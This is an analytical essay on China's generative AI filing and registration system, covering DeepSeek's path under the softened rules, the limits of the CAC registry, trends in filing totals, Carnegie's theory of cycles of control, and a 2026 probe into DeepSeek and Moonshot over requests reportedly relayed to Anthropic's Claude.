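DeepSeek filed its chatbot in April 2024 and released a model at the world frontier nine months later, so the rules evidently didn't stop it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) goes further and presents filing as helpful. It opens its November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), by naming innovation as one of the aims of filing, alongside orderly use. According to Cui, the CAC reported in July 2025 that some Chinese services had become world leaders and that registered users had passed 600 million.

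Trivium China calls DeepSeek "more of an inevitability than an anomaly" because so many Chinese companies were competing to build foundation models. The regulator plays little part in this explanation, which requires only that the rules allowed such competition, not that they helped.

A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives reasons to doubt the CAC's version. By the time DeepSeek filed, regulators had already softened their requirements. Their April 2023 draft had required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which Carnegie considers effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes. Baidu, which had just released its Ernie Bot to invited users, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final rules adopted many of the suggestions, and the National Development and Reform Commission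 (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, was the second signatory, after the CAC.

R1 succeeded under the softened rules, so its success is not evidence about the stricter ones regulators first wanted. Carnegie still describes the technical standards that followed as highly burdensome and warns that a return to tighter control could constrain the innovation that produced DeepSeek.

One success also can't show how much the filing system hinders companies. Measuring that would require an estimate of how many gave up or launched late, and the CAC publishes only the services that got through. A start-up that ran out of money while still fine-tuning its model would not appear on the list.

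Trivium found only 13 foreign multinationals in the filing records, with 19 tools between them. Only the Australian design company Canva offered a tool for other businesses to build on. Trivium attributes the low number to Beijing's technical and regulatory barriers and to political risk in the companies' home countries. The same barriers may have helped Chinese developers. Carnegie argues that censorship and regulation helped an earlier generation of Chinese internet companies grow quickly by shielding them from Western rivals.

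Another reason DeepSeek is a poor test case is that it depended less on a consumer launch than most of its competitors. Its founder also controlled a hedge fund, and it could publish weights without filing them. If officials had held up the chatbot for six months, DeepSeek would have lost users in China, but its researchers could have kept training and publishing. In the same delay, a start-up whose only product was a companion app would have had nothing to sell. Since one entry covers a whole model family, DeepSeek may also have done most of its compliance work before R1 existed.

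A shortage of advanced chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the filing rules did. Carnegie reported in mid-2025 that the shortage might be delaying R2, the expected successor to R1. The evidence suggests only that a well-funded research lab could reach the frontier under the softened rules, and it gives little indication of how much filing burdened other developers.

### What the registry could have told outsiders

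Trivium also argued that foreigners needn't have been so surprised by R1, because the Chinese government publishes a list of the country's public generative AI tools. It combined the CAC's records up to April 2025 and counted 3,739 tools from roughly 2,000 companies, with 3,234 from the deep synthesis algorithm lists and 505 from the newer generative AI lists. The 505 is well above the 346 filings the CAC announced that month, probably because it also includes registered apps.

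In August 2024, DeepSeek was entry 152 on the CAC's list, and the entry gave no sign of how good its model was. The number of records a company held was also a misleading guide to model quality. By April 2025, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, Tencent had 52, and DeepSeek had three, the same as Moonshot. Trivium concludes that having many records mostly means a company has many subsidiaries and apps.

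Trivium suggests a better filter, counting only tools that companies offer to other businesses through an API, which leaves 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. DeepSeek would probably have passed, since it had filed an algorithm as a "technology supporter", but so would hundreds of companies that never built anything comparable. An analyst would have needed to read DeepSeek's papers or try its earlier open models to pick it out, and would then have had little need for the list.

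Trivium calls its findings preliminary, says there are probably some duplicates, and checked only samples of the information it had added. It used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by industry and then reviewed 500 of the results. Trivium also gives China's three state telecom operators a total of 75 tools, but its separate figures for them add up to 85.

Qian later analysed more than 6,000 records to study who is building AI in China and where, a question better suited to the data. Private companies led both model development and deployment throughout 2023–2025. State-linked organisations mostly worked on narrower applications, such as medical assistants for five public hospitals and customer-service bots for seven state-controlled banks. Five provinces accounted for more than 80% of the activity. Qian concludes that Chinese AI looks less like a centrally planned race than is usually claimed.

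The records have serious gaps for anyone trying to spot the next frontier model. They leave out internal, military and overseas work, run a few months behind events, and don't include new versions of a model that has already been filed. Because of this last gap, new filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025 even as they rapidly released better models, so someone using the number of filings to track China's progress at the frontier would have seen a slowdown.

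So Trivium was right that the list could have corrected a general impression that China was doing little in generative AI, but readers could not have learned from it that DeepSeek in particular was worth watching.

### Did filing become quicker and easier?

The CAC's totals have grown quickly since then. The table combines figures from Cui and the CAC with figures from MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The June 2026 row is Yicai's totals minus the July and August additions.

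| Date | Services filed, total | Apps registered, total | New filings per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | 0 | about 14 (from mid-August) |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | about 20 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | about 37 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 40 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 62 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | about 67 |

Carnegie cites the rise from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that approvals were accelerating. But the Interim Measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose by less than half in 2024, and the larger increase came in 2025.

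The pace of new filings in 2026 was uneven. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings for January and February, a period that includes the Lunar New Year holiday. Digital Policy Alert then reported 72 for March and April, which leaves about 120 for May and June.

Registration, the lighter procedure, grew even faster than filing. In 2024 filings outnumbered registrations by more than two to one, but in the first ten months of 2026 local offices registered 520 apps while 497 services completed filing. This roughly matches Trivium's 2025 prediction that companies would build fewer foundation models and start building applications on the best ones. The prediction of fewer foundation models looks weaker, because filings also kept rising, but a filed service may well be a fine-tuned copy of an open model.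 Trivium suspected this of most of the 971 tools with "large model" in their records.

There is less information about speed. In February 2026, Beijing officials said the city's average filing time had fallen from four months to two and credited one-to-one guidance for companies, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing's average matters because the city had about 30% of the country's filings at the start of the year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). But filing could take much longer in a province with few applicants and less experienced staff.

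Beijing's internet regulator set up four "service stations" that explain the rules, guide companies through filing and check their documents before submission. At a July press conference covered by Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026), an official said that this had greatly shortened the process. The regulator had also held nearly 30 training events for more than 1,800 companies. Applicants who know what officials want should need fewer rounds of revision, which suggests that revisions took up some of the time spent on filing.

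It is unclear when officials start counting the wait. If they count from formal submission, the average no longer includes the work a company does beforehand with a service station, and the real wait may have fallen by less than half.

Most of the growth in filings probably came from an increase in applicants. Qian found that filings of newly developed models jumped about six months after R1's release, and deployments of existing models after about three. Given the time officials take to review filings, these delays are consistent with companies rushing to use DeepSeek or compete with it. Open models also made it much cheaper to build something worth filing.

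Local governments also encouraged filings by paying for them. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of other cities offered between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. For a small company that had only fine-tuned an open model, the reward could exceed the cost of the work. Qian therefore warns against treating filing totals as a measure of innovation.

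The written pass marks stayed the same, but officials had been stricter in practice than the marks required, and they could also have relaxed that practice. Carnegie suggests they might have done so because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage than a social media post that millions of people share. Carnegie also thinks officials had become more confident in companies' ability to control what their models produce.

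The CAC does not publish the proportion of applicants who give up or the average number of rounds before officials are satisfied, either of which would help to settle this. Without those figures, the best reading is that the totals were driven by demand and the speed by experience, though some leniency is possible. Leniency could become more likely under Beijing's plan to let the service stations handle some registrations themselves and to judge the stations each year partly on how many they complete. The stations will also answer for the quality of the products, and officials will carry out spot checks.

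### Does success bring back control?

Carnegie's main argument is that China's leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and reassert control when they feel strong. Carnegie divides the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | China still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
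| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | High, after success in facial recognition | Growth back to 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, record fines for tech companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules for generative AI |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | High, after R1 | Weak | Undecided |

According to Carnegie, economic growth and leaders' confidence in China's AI had always risen and fallen together before 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. R1 raised that confidence while the economy was weak. This gave leaders a reason to tighten control, but the economy also needed AI companies to do well. In the first quarter of 2025, venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half from a year earlier.

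The evidence on DeepSeek itself suggested that officials were tightening control. Authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screened investors before letting them meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that the government might classify as state secrets. Carnegie also mentions that leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States, and that new rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025.

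The theory has some problems. In the first era, the economy was strong but China saw itself as behind, and regulation was light. Confidence may therefore matter more than growth, but four periods are too few to separate the two. The crackdown also had other causes, as Carnegie acknowledges, including Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality and the approach of the Communist Party's centenary in 2021. The forecast for the current era is also hard to disprove, because confidence would explain a return of control and the weak economy would explain its absence.

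The events of 2026 still give the argument some support. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, lists several developments in July. The CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect. The NDRC, which Carnegie had described as a growth-minded counterweight to the CAC, called for faster work on a national AI law, which China had put off during the catch-up years.

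But the same bulletin lists draft measures to promote the AI industry in Hangzhou, Xiamen and Wuhan. Beijing's regulator removed 57 apps and 2,337 accounts during the campaign while its service stations were helping companies to file. Officials seem to be pursuing growth and control at once, rather than returning to the crackdown of 2020–2022, by giving companies that cooperate quicker entry and doing more policing after launch.

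On 10 September the American AI company Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of passing their customers' requests to its model, Claude, to collect the answers. Twelve days later The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* (2026), citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the CAC was investigating whether those two companies had exposed sensitive user data by doing so.

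The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the specific examples in Anthropic's report, not the scale of the alleged traffic. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), Alibaba allegedly accounted for more than 151 million of about 190 million exchanges, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for 12.1 million within 14 days in July. Officials questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. Neither company had commented publicly by then.

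Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western press reports, adds that officials visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had reached an American company in breach of Chinese data security rules. This account warrants some caution because it is second-hand and all the reporting seems to rely on unnamed sources.

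If the reports are right, the investigation is only weak evidence for Carnegie's cycle. A foreign company's accusation set it off, and a Chinese regulator would probably have looked into a possible leak of military data whether or not it felt confident. The focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot instead of Alibaba also suggests that officials cared more about what had left the country than about copying from American models.

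The case also involves a practice that filing was poorly placed to catch. A company could pass the official tests and later send some of its users' questions to a different model abroad. People in China would then get answers from an unfiled model through a service with a valid filing number.

Carnegie's argument fits controls on technology, staff and data better than it fits filing. Investor screening, the surrendered passports, the export rules proposed in October and the September investigation all concern valuable things leaving China, and they became more prominent as DeepSeek's reputation grew. Controls on entry to the domestic market didn't tighten in the same way. In September and October 2026, after the investigation began, another 133 services completed filing, more than in any earlier two-month reporting period that year.
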